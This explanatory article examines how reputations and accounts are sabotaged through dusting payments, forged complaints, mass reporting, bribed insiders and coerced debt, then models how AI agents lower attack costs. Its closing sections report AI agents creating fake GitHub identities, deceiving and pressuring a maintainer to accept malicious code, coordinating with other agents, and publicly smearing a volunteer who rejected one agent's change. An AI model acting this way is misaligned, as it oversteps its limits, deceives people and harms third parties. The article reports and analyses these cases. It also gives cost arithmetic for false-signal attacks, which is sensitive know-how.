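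Aave had connected its website to data from TRM Labs, a compliance company. Aave first explained that the data covered every wallet that had interacted with Tornado Cash since the sanctions, including those that had merely received dust. It later said that TRM Labs had made no mistake and that Aave's own website had misused the data. Both statements can be true, because the recipients' wallets had interacted with Tornado Cash, and the mistake was to treat receiving money as a reason to block them.

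CryptoSlate's *Aave confirms TRM Labs API blocked “dusted” Ethereum wallets* reported that Aave soon restored access. Blocked users could also have reached Aave's lending software through other websites, since it runs on Ethereum itself. So the damage was small. But the victims included celebrities and company founders, and Aave responded to an outcry on social media. An ordinary owner of a blocked wallet might have waited longer.

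In September 2022 OFAC said that its rules technically applied to such payments, so American recipients were supposed to report them as blocked property. It added that it would not make late reports an enforcement priority if the wallet had no other sanctions connection, according to the National Law Review. The November 2024 appeals court decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* would probably lead OFAC to withdraw or amend this guidance, according to an annotated copy of the official answer, *OFAC FAQ 1078*.

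Unsolicited transfers have since become widespread. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (Dau, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) counted about 56 million between November 2022 and May 2025 that served one scam. The scammer creates an address that resembles one the target has paid before and makes it appear in the target's payment history, hoping the target will copy it by mistake. The scammer wants to steal from the target, not frame them, but the scam shows how cheaply outsiders can add links to other people's wallets.

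These transfers also reveal a gap in the rule that protected Tom. About 49 million of them appear in Ethereum's records as transfers from the target to the scammer, although the target never authorised them. Scammers can create such records with fake currencies or transfers of zero. A detector that counts only links the target created therefore has to check who authorised each transfer, not just which address is recorded as the sender. Dau and colleagues didn't examine whether any risk-scoring service fails to make this check.

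A payment from a flagged address becomes weaker evidence against its recipient as more unsolicited money circulates. Suppose that 1 percent of wallets belong to criminals and that half of these have received money from a flagged address, compared with 1 in 1,000 honest wallets. A wallet that has received such money has an 83 percent chance of belonging to a criminal. If pranksters and scammers raise the share among honest wallets to 1 in 10, the chance falls to about 5 percent, and a detector that still flags these wallets will be wrong about 19 times out of 20. Its operator would probably notice so many errors, but not an attack on a single rival, which hardly changes these proportions.

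### Freezing a bank account with one transfer

Criminals in South Korea have made a business of exploiting the same weakness. Voice phishing, in which callers trick people into transferring money, is common enough there to have its own law, the *Special Act on the Prevention of Telecommunications-based Financial Fraud*. Until August 2024, the Act defined an "account exploited for fraud" (in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English version) as one that had received a victim's money, regardless of what the holder knew. When a victim applied for help and the bank's check of the transactions supported the suspicion, the bank had to suspend payments from the whole account immediately. A bank that failed to do so was liable for the victim's loss, which gave banks a reason to freeze accounts when in doubt.

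Criminals exploited this by sending stolen money to an account and then demanding payment to get it unfrozen. Bang reported in 2022, in *The One Who Flies Above the Runner*, that a gang caught by the Incheon police had done this to more than 350 illegal gambling sites. The gang split up the proceeds of phishing and paid small parts into the sites' accounts, putting a Telegram contact in the field for the sender's name. A few thousand won could freeze an account holding hundreds of millions. The operators couldn't go to the police, so they paid between 1 million and 20 million won each. The total was more than 800 million won, or a little over 2 million per site.

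By July 2023 the extortionists were also targeting self-employed people and small businesses that had done nothing illegal, according to Asia Economy's *Stopping Voice Phishing Using Bank Account Threats and Easy Remittance Abuse*. A shop has to publish its account number or give it to customers, so it can hardly avoid unwanted deposits. Under KLRI's text, account holders could object by showing that they had received the money in return for goods or services. An unrequested deposit came without a sale, so the shop owner had to prove instead that the account had no part in the fraud.

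In 2023 the government planned to suspend only part of an account once the holder had explained the situation. Parliament passed an amended act in February 2024, which took effect on 28 August. Asia Economy's *Voice Phishing Damage from Easy Remittance Abuse to Be Blocked Faster* describes the faster relief procedure the act created for victims of account blackmail.

The value of the attack depends on how much money the bank withholds. When a deposit of 5,000 won leads the bank to freeze 500 million won, the target loses access to 100,000 times the amount deposited. If the bank withholds only the deposit, the target loses the use of 5,000 won that never belonged to them, and has little reason to pay anyone.

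The change didn't end the practice. In December 2025 Asia Economy's *Unknown Money in Your Account?* reported that it was rapidly increasing. Some attackers didn't need stolen money, since they could transfer their own and then tell the bank that a phishing caller had tricked them. Such a report also blocked remote transactions from all of the recipient's accounts. In one case a stranger sent a man 1 million won on a Friday night, then spent the next three days sending him 1 won at a time with messages threatening to report him. Other attackers froze accounts out of revenge and never asked for money, so refusing to pay didn't help their victims.

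Korean banks suspended 27,652 accounts in 2023 and 32,409 in 2024, a rise of 17 percent. Asia Economy cites the figures as a sign of growing abuse, but they include accounts that criminals used for phishing, and nobody has published a count of the innocent accounts. Experts advise victims not to contact the sender and to return the money only through the bank's official procedure. Anyone who spends it may face a charge of embezzlement.

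In May 2026 the Financial Supervisory Service, the regulator, set the first deadline for banks to review objections. Asia Economy's *Account Frozen by Voice Phishing?* explains that banks now have five business days, or up to 13 with extensions if documents are missing. Earlier victims had faced restrictions for months. The bank must promptly release everything except the deposit if the deposit is small, the account has no previous suspensions and its other transactions are clearly living expenses.

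The last condition suits private individuals better than shops. A shop's account is full of payments from strangers, so it may have to go through the ordinary review. Even five business days without access to its money could stop the shop from paying suppliers or staff, which may be enough to make it give in to a modest extortion demand.

### What association catches

Investigators can reply that, despite these drawbacks, the method finds fraud that other checks miss. Wu and Chen (2021), in *Connecting The Dots To Combat Collective Fraud*, analysed a company's campaign that paid customers for inviting ten new users. They grouped accounts linked by invitations, then looked for odd groups, such as long chains in which each new account invited the next. Their group checks flagged about 30,000 of the 93,000 accounts, while simpler checks, such as looking for three or more accounts on the same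 phone, flagged about 5,700.

Fraudsters can keep each account looking normal by spreading their activity over many, so some of the difference must be real, but the number of accounts overstates it. The simple checks found 4,396 suspicious bonus payments and the group checks found 2,648. Using both uncovered about 1,030 more payments than the simple checks alone. At $7 each, those extra payments cost the company a little over $7,000. Many of the other accounts had presumably served only as invited guests.

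Wu and Chen report that 94.7 percent of the accounts their combined method flagged were fraudulent, and that it caught 81.9 percent of all fraudulent accounts. They relied on risk scores from another company, Tencent, to decide which accounts were fraudulent, so the figures partly measure agreement between two detectors. Wu also worked for TigerGraph, which sells the database they used. If the 94.7 percent figure is right and applies to all 33,346 flagged accounts, about 1,800 of them were innocent.

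The method also found rings on a live platform. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes criminals who attached stolen credit cards to Sybil accounts, topped up the balances and cashed out through fake sales with colluding merchants. The platform's staff wrote emergency rules about the number and size of top-ups. Meanwhile, a system that combined links between accounts with a weak warning sign unrelated to payments, the use of software that disguises a device, also detected the attack. It flagged thousands of accounts over about two months. Only about a tenth of them were on the list of confirmed culprits, so it is unclear how many of the rest were innocent.

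Neither study deals with framing, but the evidence they use would be harder to plant than a payment, because Tom decides which phone he uses and whether he runs software to disguise it. Mark could only make his own accounts look suspicious in these ways, and he would still need a link to Tom for the suspicion to spread.

Asia Economy's *Voice Phishing Information Sharing Blocks 66.3 Billion Won in Damages* reports that Korean banks, telecom companies and investigators shared 463,000 suspicious cases in nine months, which led to the suspension of 7,009 accounts. The authorities estimate that this prevented losses of 66.3 billion won, but they don't say how many of the account holders later proved their innocence. Rules that took effect on 4 August 2026 make sharing easier, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom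 and Investigation Data* (2026). Sharing could spread a false suspicion from one bank to all the others. It could also help to clear victims, because only pooled records would show that the same sender had paid small sums into dozens of unrelated accounts at different banks.

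## How do false reports and false records lower a score?

Some systems give certain statements far more weight than a rating. A South Korean bank can freeze an account after one person's phishing report, a trademark owner's complaint can take a product off sale, and a lender's report of a missed payment goes into the borrower's credit file. An attacker who can forge such a statement, or get somebody with authority to make it, doesn't need hundreds of accounts to post bad ratings.

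If a shop has 2,000 ratings with a mean of 4.6 stars, 400 false one-star ratings lower the mean to 4.0, but customers can still buy from it. A single complaint that its goods are counterfeit can make its listings disappear, because a complaint leads to a yes-or-no decision. The shop's good ratings don't help much with that decision, since few buyers can tell a good copy from the original.

### Why platforms remove first and check later

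A platform has to decide how to respond to a complaint before it knows whether the complaint is true. Suppose a listing earns the seller 1,000 yuan while the dispute lasts, and earns the platform 50 yuan in commission. If the complaint is genuine and the platform leaves the listing up, the platform expects to lose 1,000 yuan in compensation and legal costs. If more than 1 in 20 complaints is genuine, ignoring a complaint costs the platform more than 50 yuan on average, so it loses less money by removing the listing.

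Now suppose that 40 percent of complaints are genuine and that a quick, reliable check costs 100 yuan in staff time. Removing every listing without a check costs the platform 50 yuan per complaint and honest sellers an average of 600. Checking first costs the platform 120 yuan, including the lost commission on the counterfeits it finds, and costs honest sellers nothing. The platform therefore saves 70 yuan per complaint by not checking.

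These figures are invented, but some complainants have done worse than 40 percent. According to the payments news site PYMNTS, Alibaba stopped processing complaints from Hangzhou Wangwei Technology, a reputation-protection agency that had filed thousands of them. Since 2015, more than 60 percent were withdrawn after the merchants appealed. Alibaba called that rate "far beyond the normal", so the usual share of false complaints is presumably lower. However, the 60 percent excludes merchants who gave up without appealing.

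Blocking a dishonest complainant works only if the complainant uses its own name. Taking longer over a decision doesn't help either if the platform checks only the document submitted. Tong Jiangang altered a patent evaluation to reverse its conclusion and used it to get a competitor's pressure cooker removed from Taobao. He filed his complaint on 28 March 2016, and Taobao upheld it on 7 April, according to China Daily. Taobao could have exposed the change in those ten days by asking the office that wrote the evaluation.

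### Forged trademark complaints on Taobao

Wang Lei sold sportswear on Taobao, including Under Armour goods. In December 2016 Taobao received a complaint in Under Armour's name that his products were counterfeit, and deleted his listings. According to Kangxin's *A Case Regarding Online Complaint with Bad-faith on E-commerce Platform* (2020), Wang sent evidence that he had bought the goods from an authorised distributor in the United States, and Taobao restored the listings.

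Taobao then received a letter with what appeared to be Under Armour's official seal, stating that the company had ended its relationship with that distributor. Taobao deleted the listings again and lowered the shop's ranking. Jiang Hai, a rival seller who dealt in counterfeit Under Armour products, had made both the complaint and the letter. In a separate criminal case over those counterfeits, he admitted making the seal. The letter had come from a Chinese email account registered with his wife's phone number.

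Wang had produced invoices and named a supplier, which is what an honest seller can do. Jiang's second forgery discredited the supplier, so the invoices now counted against Wang. Taobao could have caught the forgery by contacting Under Armour at an address it already knew was the company's.

The shop's monthly sales fell from 8.4 million yuan in March 2017 to 4.8 million in April, and were 3.5 million in October 2018. Taobao was still applying the penalties at the time of the hearing, and the court considered the effect of the demotion irreversible. It awarded Wang 2.1 million yuan, including his reasonable costs. If his profit was a tenth of his sales, the award would have covered about six months of lost profit at April's level of sales. The season or other factors may have caused some of the fall, but sales were still low a year and a half later.

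Rouse's *First Unfair Competition Case Ruled by Hangzhou Internet Court* almost certainly describes the same dispute, although it doesn't name the parties. In January 2019 the court awarded 2.1 million yuan to the owner of a Taobao sportswear shop. A rival selling the same brand had complained about the shop on 31 December 2016, using forged authorisation papers and trademark certificates. The platform, the month, the trade and the sum all match.

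Other forgers wanted money from the target. From May to July 2016, the brothers Liang Tiejun and Liang Tiemin used a fake internet domain and falsified proof to file intellectual property complaints against Taobao sellers, then offered to withdraw them for a "license fee". They extorted between 1,000 and 30,000 yuan from each of 98 sellers, according to The Drum's *Chinese court sentences two brothers to prison for extorting Taobao vendors*. The Hangzhou gang that had threatened merchants with bad ratings a few years earlier asked for 200 to 300 yuan. The difference may reflect the size of the sellers each group targeted, but a seller also has good reason to pay more to keep a listing than to avoid a bad rating.

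Alibaba found the brothers by analysing its data and told the police in August 2016. A court in Guangdong sentenced Liang Tiemin to a year and a half in prison and his brother to eight months, and fined them 15,000 yuan in total. If all 98 sellers paid at least 1,000 yuan, the brothers took more than six times what they were fined.

A complainant may also misuse rights it really holds, in which case there is no forgery to find. *Abusing IP rights to harass genuine rights holder* (Lyu, 2024) describes a December 2023 ruling in favour of Suzhou Shikang Protective Equipment, whose opponents had interfered with its use of its own rights. Shikang covered all of its opponents' actions in a single lawsuit. A target who answers complaints one by one may never get anyone to look at the pattern.

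### Mass reporting

Social media companies accept complaints from any user, but an ordinary user's complaint carries little weight, so an attacker may try to send many. Suppose that 1 account in 1,000 breaks a rule, and that users are three times as likely to report an account that does. One report raises the probability of a violation from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Ten independent reports multiply the odds by three ten times, or by about 59,000, and raise the probability to 98 percent. Ten reports from a group that agreed to file them are no stronger evidence than one, so the probability stays at 0.3 percent, but a system that treated them as independent would put it at 98 percent.

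In December 2021 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced that it had removed a Vietnamese network for mass reporting. Gleicher (2021) says in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* that the network's members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against activists and other critics of the government. Most members used real or duplicate accounts, so a check for fake identities would have missed many of them. The Vietnamese government responded that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

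A few months later, Meta removed a Russian network of about 200 accounts that had repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations such as hate speech and bullying (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022*). Euronews (2022) reported that the accounts coordinated mainly in a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members. Neither of Meta's announcements gives the number of targets who lost their accounts, so they are better evidence of the attempts than of their success.

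Some recent attacks in Serbia succeeded. MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by a European alliance for press freedom, reports that a Serbian journalists' association recorded at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of independent media between 8 and 30 January 2026. Meta suspended two photojournalists' accounts after dozens of fake profiles had reported them. Other attackers sent thousands of fake followers to news outlets' accounts instead of reporting them, and Meta suspended those accounts for unusual activity. This resembles the fake orders on Taobao, because accounts normally buy followers to benefit themselves.

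SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital rights group, is more cautious about the cause in *Instagram Sabotage* (2026). The group collected testimony from 20 users and found that follower surges and suspensions didn't always occur together. Meta suspended the civil society organisation CRTA, which had no surge in followers, while the news site Zoomer had a surge and kept its account. Only Meta's records could show what triggered each suspension.

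The SHARE Foundation also found that attacks usually began on Friday evenings, probably so that both the target and Meta would react slowly. Automated support couldn't resolve the cases, but most users eventually reached a person, who promptly restored the account. A few days' delay hardly affects Meta, but it can keep a news outlet from covering a weekend's protests. Restored accounts were still open to attack, and several outlets had a new influx of fake followers a week later.

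Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* examined five journalists and activists in Bangladesh whose Facebook accounts Meta suspended on 21 and 22 May 2026, soon after strangers had contacted them. Meta accused three of them of adult sexual solicitation and one of human exploitation, and gave the fifth no reason. One activist with a verified account briefly regained access, then lost it for good. The journalist Zyma Islam lost her account a second time on 30 June and recovered it on 10 July. A group supporting Bangladesh's former ruling party claimed responsibility for a larger campaign, but Dismislab couldn't verify this.

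Two months before these suspensions, Meta announced that its AI systems caught twice as much sexual solicitation as its human reviewers and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. Dismislab could not establish whether those systems made the decisions in the five cases. Even if they did, fewer mistakes overall would not protect an account that somebody had framed, as with the better fraud detector on the imaginary marketplace.

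Victims often have no proof that anyone organised the reports against them. In March 2026 Adonay Berhane, the most-followed TikTok creator in Ethiopia, with 5.4 million followers, blamed coordinated reporting for a wave of removals of his videos. *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* (Sugebo, 2026) describes coordinated reporting as a problem that many Ethiopian creators recognise. That makes a campaign plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether a campaign or a mistake by TikTok's own software caused the removals.

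### Bribed insiders at Amazon

An attacker who can bribe the people handling complaints may not need any evidence. In September 2020 a grand jury in Seattle charged six people with paying more than $100,000 in bribes to at least ten Amazon employees and contractors, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Six indicted in connection with multi-million dollar scheme to bribe Amazon employees* (2020). The defendants advised independent Amazon sellers, and some also sold there themselves. Most of the money they made for clients came from getting suspended accounts and products back on sale, and these went on to earn more than $100 million in revenue.

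*United States v. Rosenberg* (2020), an indictment from the U.S. Attorney's Office, alleges that bribed Amazon employees used internal software for suspending sellers and products against their clients' rivals. The defendants allegedly replaced the text and pictures in other sellers' listings, sometimes with obscene images, in attacks they called "takedowns". Insiders also allegedly passed on Amazon's formulas for ranking product reviews and its criteria for suspending accounts.

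Outsiders obtained Amazon's internal rules a few years before Sebastian Joseph claimed that bad actors knew which words in a review would make Amazon suppress a product. The leak lends his claim some support, but it doesn't show that the same rules still applied or that anyone used them in the cases he saw.

Amazon kept a log of each seller's complaints, suspensions and reinstatements but did not show it to the seller, so a target couldn't see that an employee had acted without a complaint or a reason. Amazon could look for suspensions that matched no recorded complaint, but this check would miss suspensions based on forged complaints, which leave normal entries in the log.

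The conspirators also used forged complaints, and Amazon suspended one competitor because of a false intellectual property complaint by Hadis Nuhanovic and others, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Amazon seller and consultant sentenced to 20 months in prison*. Joseph Nilsen, who coordinated much of the scheme, received 18 months, according to the IRS's *Final two U.S. based defendants in Amazon bribery case sentenced* (2023). Ephraim Rosenberg, after whom the case is named, received probation with a year of home confinement. Investigators found no evidence that he had attacked other sellers, according to the IRS's *Brooklyn, NY, consultant for Amazon sellers sentenced to home detention and fine* (2023).

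### Debts in somebody else's name

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on how most Americans repay their debts. Lenders use scores calculated from these files, and employers, landlords and insurers often use information from the files as well. The entries come mostly from lenders, so an attacker can't just add a complaint to somebody's file and has to create a debt that a lender will report.

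An identity thief can lower someone's credit score by borrowing in that person's name and not repaying. The lender, deceived about who borrowed the money, reports the unpaid loan under the victim's name. Federal law requires credit bureaus to delete most negative entries after seven years, but until then the loan can lower the victim's score unless the victim gets it removed.

An abusive partner can do the same thing more easily, because someone who shares a home with the target often knows the personal details that a lender asks for. Researchers call the result coerced debt. *Describing Coerced Debt in Abusive Marriages* (Littwin, Adams and colleagues, 2026) defines it as debt that abusive partners create in the other's name through fraud, coercion or manipulation. The study covers 187 women who had recently divorced abusive husbands. They had 2,833 credit accounts between them, about 15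 each, and a husband could have run up debt on any of them.

For the *2014 Coerced Debt Survey*, Adams and Littwin (2014) surveyed 1,816 women who called the American domestic violence hotline over eight weeks. Forty-six percent said that a partner's actions had hurt their credit report or score, and another 14 percent were not sure. Some 22 percent had discovered debts or bills that a partner had secretly put in their name, which is ordinary identity theft. Partners had convinced or pressured 37 percent to borrow or buy on credit against their wishes, in situations where refusing might have led to harm.

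A later analysis of about 2,000 callers found that 52 percent had experienced coerced debt, according to Michigan State University. These figures come from women who sought help and chose to answer, so they can't be applied to women in general. They also rely on the callers' own judgement of what happened to their scores. The survey may miss some damage, since 71 percent said their partner had kept financial information from them.

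Lenders can't detect coercion by checking identities more carefully. If a woman signs for a loan because her husband threatens her, the name, signature and date of birth are all genuine. In September 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, was still considering whether to count coerced debt as identity theft, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2025). Counting it as identity theft could make it easier for victims to get such debts removed from their credit files.

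The problem also extends beyond couples. The National Consumer Law Center's *Nationwide survey highlights impact of coerced debt on credit reports, financial security* lists older adults, victims of human trafficking and children in foster care among those affected. A foster child may not apply for credit for years, so a false debt can go unnoticed for a long time.

### What the credit bureaus removed in 2017

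Until 2017, credit files contained civil judgments and tax liens as well as bankruptcies, which the three companies collected from courts and tax authorities. A civil judgment is a court ruling that someone owes money, and a tax lien is a government's claim on the property of someone who hasn't paid tax. Fulford and Nagypál (2020), in *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, found that 6.3 percent of files contained a judgment or a tax lien in June 2017. A judgment stayed in the file for seven years, and paying it only added the note "satisfied".

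Someone with a grudge against a judge or a tax inspector might therefore have tried to damage the official's credit with a false lien. A private person's lien on the official's house would not have been enough, because credit files included only tax liens. The attacker would have had to pass the claim off as a tax lien or win a court judgment for an invented debt. A person's credit could also suffer by accident if a company matched someone else's judgment to their file.

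The rules changed because of such errors. Over 30 state attorneys general had accused the three companies of breaking credit reporting law, and a 2015 settlement led to stricter standards. From 1 July 2017, a court or tax record had to include a name, an address and either a Social Security number or a date of birth, and the companies had to refresh it at least every 90 days. All civil judgments disappeared from the files that month, along with 49 percent of tax liens, according to *Public Records* (Clarkberg and Kambara, 2018). The remaining tax liens were gone by April 2018.

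Since then, false judgments and false tax liens have not been able to lower a score calculated from these files. Bankruptcies stayed in the files because their records already contained enough identifying details, so a bankruptcy filed falsely in the target's name might still appear in them. Identity theft and coerced debt also remain possible, because in both cases the lender has the target's real details.

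The change also shows how much a single record could affect a score. People with a judgment or lien had an average score of 577, 119 points below everyone else's. Most of that gap had other causes, since 89 percent of people with these records had also been at least 90 days late on a debt, compared with 34 percent of other people. When the records disappeared, their scores typically rose by about 15 points or hardly changed, and three-quarters of them stayed in the same score band.

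Fifteen points is probably an underestimate for a deliberate attack. Clarkberg and Kambara point out that a person's other unpaid debts may reduce the effect of removing a record. An official with a spotless file has no such debts, so a false judgment could have lowered the score more. The same may be true of a single false loan today.

Lenders seem to have lost very little when judgments and liens were removed from credit reports. *Public records, credit scores, and credit performance* (Brennecke, Clarkberg and Kambara, 2019) compared people who had had a judgment or lien with people who hadn't, over nine months in each of three years. After the removals, 10.6 percent of the first group fell at least 90 days behind on a loan, against 3.7 percent of the others. Most of this difference disappeared when people in the same score band were compared, and the remaining gap was about as large as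 it had been before the removals, so the scores had apparently captured most of the risk from other information. The test is rough, because the bands were wide and lenders usually judge scores over 24 months rather than nine.

The effect on borrowers was larger. Fulford and Nagypál estimate that having a judgment or lien removed from their file raised a low-scoring person's chance of having a credit card by 2.3 percentage points within a year, from 48.4 percent, and of having a car loan by 1.3 points, from 31.4 percent. Another version of their paper, *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, puts the gains at 1.2 and 0.5 points. Total lending to low-scoring people didn't change much, so others received less. Those who lost out had no judgment or lien, but their score and state put them in a group where many people did, and lenders could no longer tell them apart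 from people who had one.

The three companies may bring back records that meet the new standards, although Brennecke and colleagues saw no sign of this in 2019. Other agencies were still selling judgments and tax liens to lenders at the time, so a lender who bought those records could still refuse somebody a loan because of a false judgment, even though the judgment no longer affected the score.

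## What do AI agents change about cost and scale?

Most of the sabotage described so far took a lot of human labor. The umbrella shop's attackers needed staff and paid helpers to place orders, and the Vietnamese mass-reporting network needed members to file complaints. An AI agent could do much of this work. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by opening web pages, filling in forms and answering messages. Replacing people with agents makes an attack cheaper, but how much cheaper depends on what the attacker was paying for.

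### What an attack costs

A simple model multiplies the number of attempts by the price of each one:

cost = (signals needed ÷ share that survive filtering) × (identity + account history + purchase + content)

A signal is one rating, report or order that the system counts. Identity is the cost of opening an account that passes for a separate person, and account history is the cost of making that account look established. Purchase is the money the attacker spends on the product and doesn't get back. Content is the cost of writing the review or preparing the evidence for a complaint.

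Suppose an attacker needs 20 signals, the number that lowered the shop with 100 ratings from 4.6 to 4.0 stars. If the platform filters out half of all attempts, the attacker has to make 40. The prices in the table are invented, on the assumption that agents make account history and content much cheaper but change nothing else.

| | People only | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, per attempt | $2 | $2 |
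| Account history, per attempt | $5 | $0.50 |
| Purchase, per attempt | $15 | $15 |
| Content, per attempt | $3 | $0.05 |
| 40 attempts, purchase required | $1,000 | $702 |
| 40 attempts, no purchase required | $400 | $102 |

Using agents saves the attacker $298 whether or not the platform requires a purchase. That is 30 percent of the total cost where a purchase is required and 75 percent where it isn't. Even if agents were free, an attack would still cost $680 with a required purchase and $80 without one.

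The platform can raise the cost of an attack again by filtering more strictly. If it doesn't require a purchase, it would have to stop 87 percent of false signals, instead of 50 percent, to bring the cost back to $400. If it does require a purchase, stopping 65 percent would be enough to bring the cost back to $1,000.

Cheaper attacks mostly add victims who weren't profitable to attack before. If attacking each target costs $400, an extortionist who demands $250, the amount demanded from the Philadelphia restaurants, loses money even if every victim pays. At $102 per target, the extortionist breaks even when about two in five pay.

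Real attacks probably cost less than this even before agents, so agents would probably save attackers less than the invented figure suggests. One sender of threatening messages quoted $100 for 20 reviews. If half the reviews disappeared, 20 lasting ones would cost $200 at that price, which is half the invented figure. The sender may also have overstated the cost to justify a fee.

Formal complaints differ because one may be enough. Suppose that forging a letter from a trademark owner takes $150 in skilled work, that the account used to file the complaint costs $2, and that half of such complaints succeed. Each successful complaint then costs $304 on average. If an AI tool produces the letter for $1, the average falls to $6. This saving matters only on platforms that judge the letter by its appearance, because a platform that checks with the trademark owner would reject even a perfect forgery.

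### Can anyone recognise an AI-written review?

The share of false reviews that survive depends partly on whether they read like fakes. Older ones often did. For example, manipulated one-star reviews in the App Store were worded differently from genuine ones.

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), people who tried to tell real product reviews from reviews written by a language model were right 50.8 percent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Language models did no better at the same task, and some did worse.

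The models tended to accept reviews as real and relied on superficial features such as length, while people distrusted praise and had particular trouble identifying fake negative reviews. Their distrust of praise is reasonable, since a 2023 British government study that Meng and colleagues cite found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake and that most of the fakes were positive. But it helps slanderers, because people are less suspicious of complaints than of a shop's praise of itself.

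A detector trained to spot AI-written reviews might do better than a general-purpose model. Meng and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people struggled to spot such reviews and a specially trained model did well. They also mention studies suggesting that detectors may fail on text from an unfamiliar language model, which an attacker could choose to use.

If a filter can do no better than chance on wording, it can remove half of the false reviews only by also removing half of the genuine ones, which no platform would accept. A platform that had only the wording to judge by would therefore have to let every review through. The attacker would then need 20 attempts instead of 40, and the attack without a purchase would cost $51 instead of $102.

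Platforms can also check an account's age, its orders and the timing of its reviews, so a false review's chance of getting past them now depends mainly on the account that posts it. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems are vulnerable to automated fraud unless they can verify purchases reliably.

### Can agents open and maintain accounts?

Many sites ask a new visitor to solve a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), a study of possible replacements, reports that recent language models can solve existing CAPTCHAs and that, with a little more effort, agents can create fake accounts at scale. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) found that such puzzles no longer stop automated visitors, but that having an established account strongly affects whether some newer checks let a visitor through.

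Creating an identity has some costs besides labour, and agents don't remove those. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes a research system in which AI personas talk to scammers on Truth Social and Bluesky. Software generated the personas' usernames, passwords, profiles and portrait photos, but the researchers made each email address by hand and had to get a separate phone number for every account because most platforms ask for one. An agent could probably create the email addresses now. An attacker would still have to pay for phone numbers, and would need a new one for each account on any platform that allows only one account per number.

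Account history is different because agents can do most of the work of building it, such as logging in, posting and replying to people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network of accounts posing as Americans and Chinese immigrants that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions across several social media platforms. A year-old account still takes a year to make, but an agent can look after a thousand accounts during that year for little more than it takes to look after ten. Agents therefore help a patient attacker more than one who wants to hurt a rival quickly.

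The attacker may also lose the accounts quickly. In one campaign that OpenAI investigated, platforms removed almost 200 accounts within the first few days, according to the operators' own status report. That loss is about $1,400 if each account costs $7 to open and build up, but about $500 at the invented agent price of $2.50.

Websites also try to detect agents directly. Some agents identify themselves by signing their requests cryptographically, but *FP-Agent* (2026) points out that this voluntary scheme doesn't work against agents that don't sign. A saboteur has no reason to sign. Blocking every automated visitor would also block any honest customers who use agents to shop and write their complaints.

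### Agents that invented a colleague

The clearest evidence that agents can create false identities and use them together comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was testing how well several models could break into a simulated computer network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

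According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used fake identities to pressure one of them to approve the code.

According to SecurityBrief UK, the agent opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, and submitted its change. When the maintainer didn't accept it, the agent opened a second account, posed as an independent developer and publicly endorsed its own submission. After another refusal, it claimed the malicious code had been an accident, made superficial changes and submitted it again. It also began to email people directly. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

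The agent used the second account, a Sybil identity, for self-promotion. Accusing a rival takes the same kind of account and about the same effort as endorsing the attacker, so the incident is relevant to slander too. It also shows the limits of a small number of Sybils, since one more supporter didn't impress a person who read the code. An automatic score that counted endorsements would still have gone up.

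Several agents also cooperated without anyone arranging it. One left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind. Later agents used those accounts. In the cost model, sharing accounts spreads the cost of each account's identity and history over several attacks. If each account in the example is used against ten targets, the agents' attack without a purchase costs about $12 per target instead of $102. Shared accounts also leave a link between the attacks that investigators can find.

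This behaviour was uncommon but not a one-off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. The other two came from one run with an OpenAI model. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its limits, but AISI also saw such behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. The conditions were unusual, so Mythos 5's rate of about one run in five is weak evidence of how often a model with its normal safeguards would do the same.

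In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation into why the agent had deceived people without being told to. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), describes simulated replays of the test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar but weaker results.

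The cost model assumes that somebody has decided to attack and is comparing prices. These experiments raise the possibility that a shop owner could ask an agent to improve the shop's ranking and the agent could choose to damage a competitor. Nobody has documented such a case. If it happened, the owner could truthfully deny ordering the attack, but a platform looking for a motive would still find that the owner had one.

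### A grudge against a volunteer

An agent had attacked someone's reputation outside a test a few months earlier. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a small change from an AI agent because the volunteers had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. Its account appeared to run on OpenClaw, a program that lets people operate such agents.

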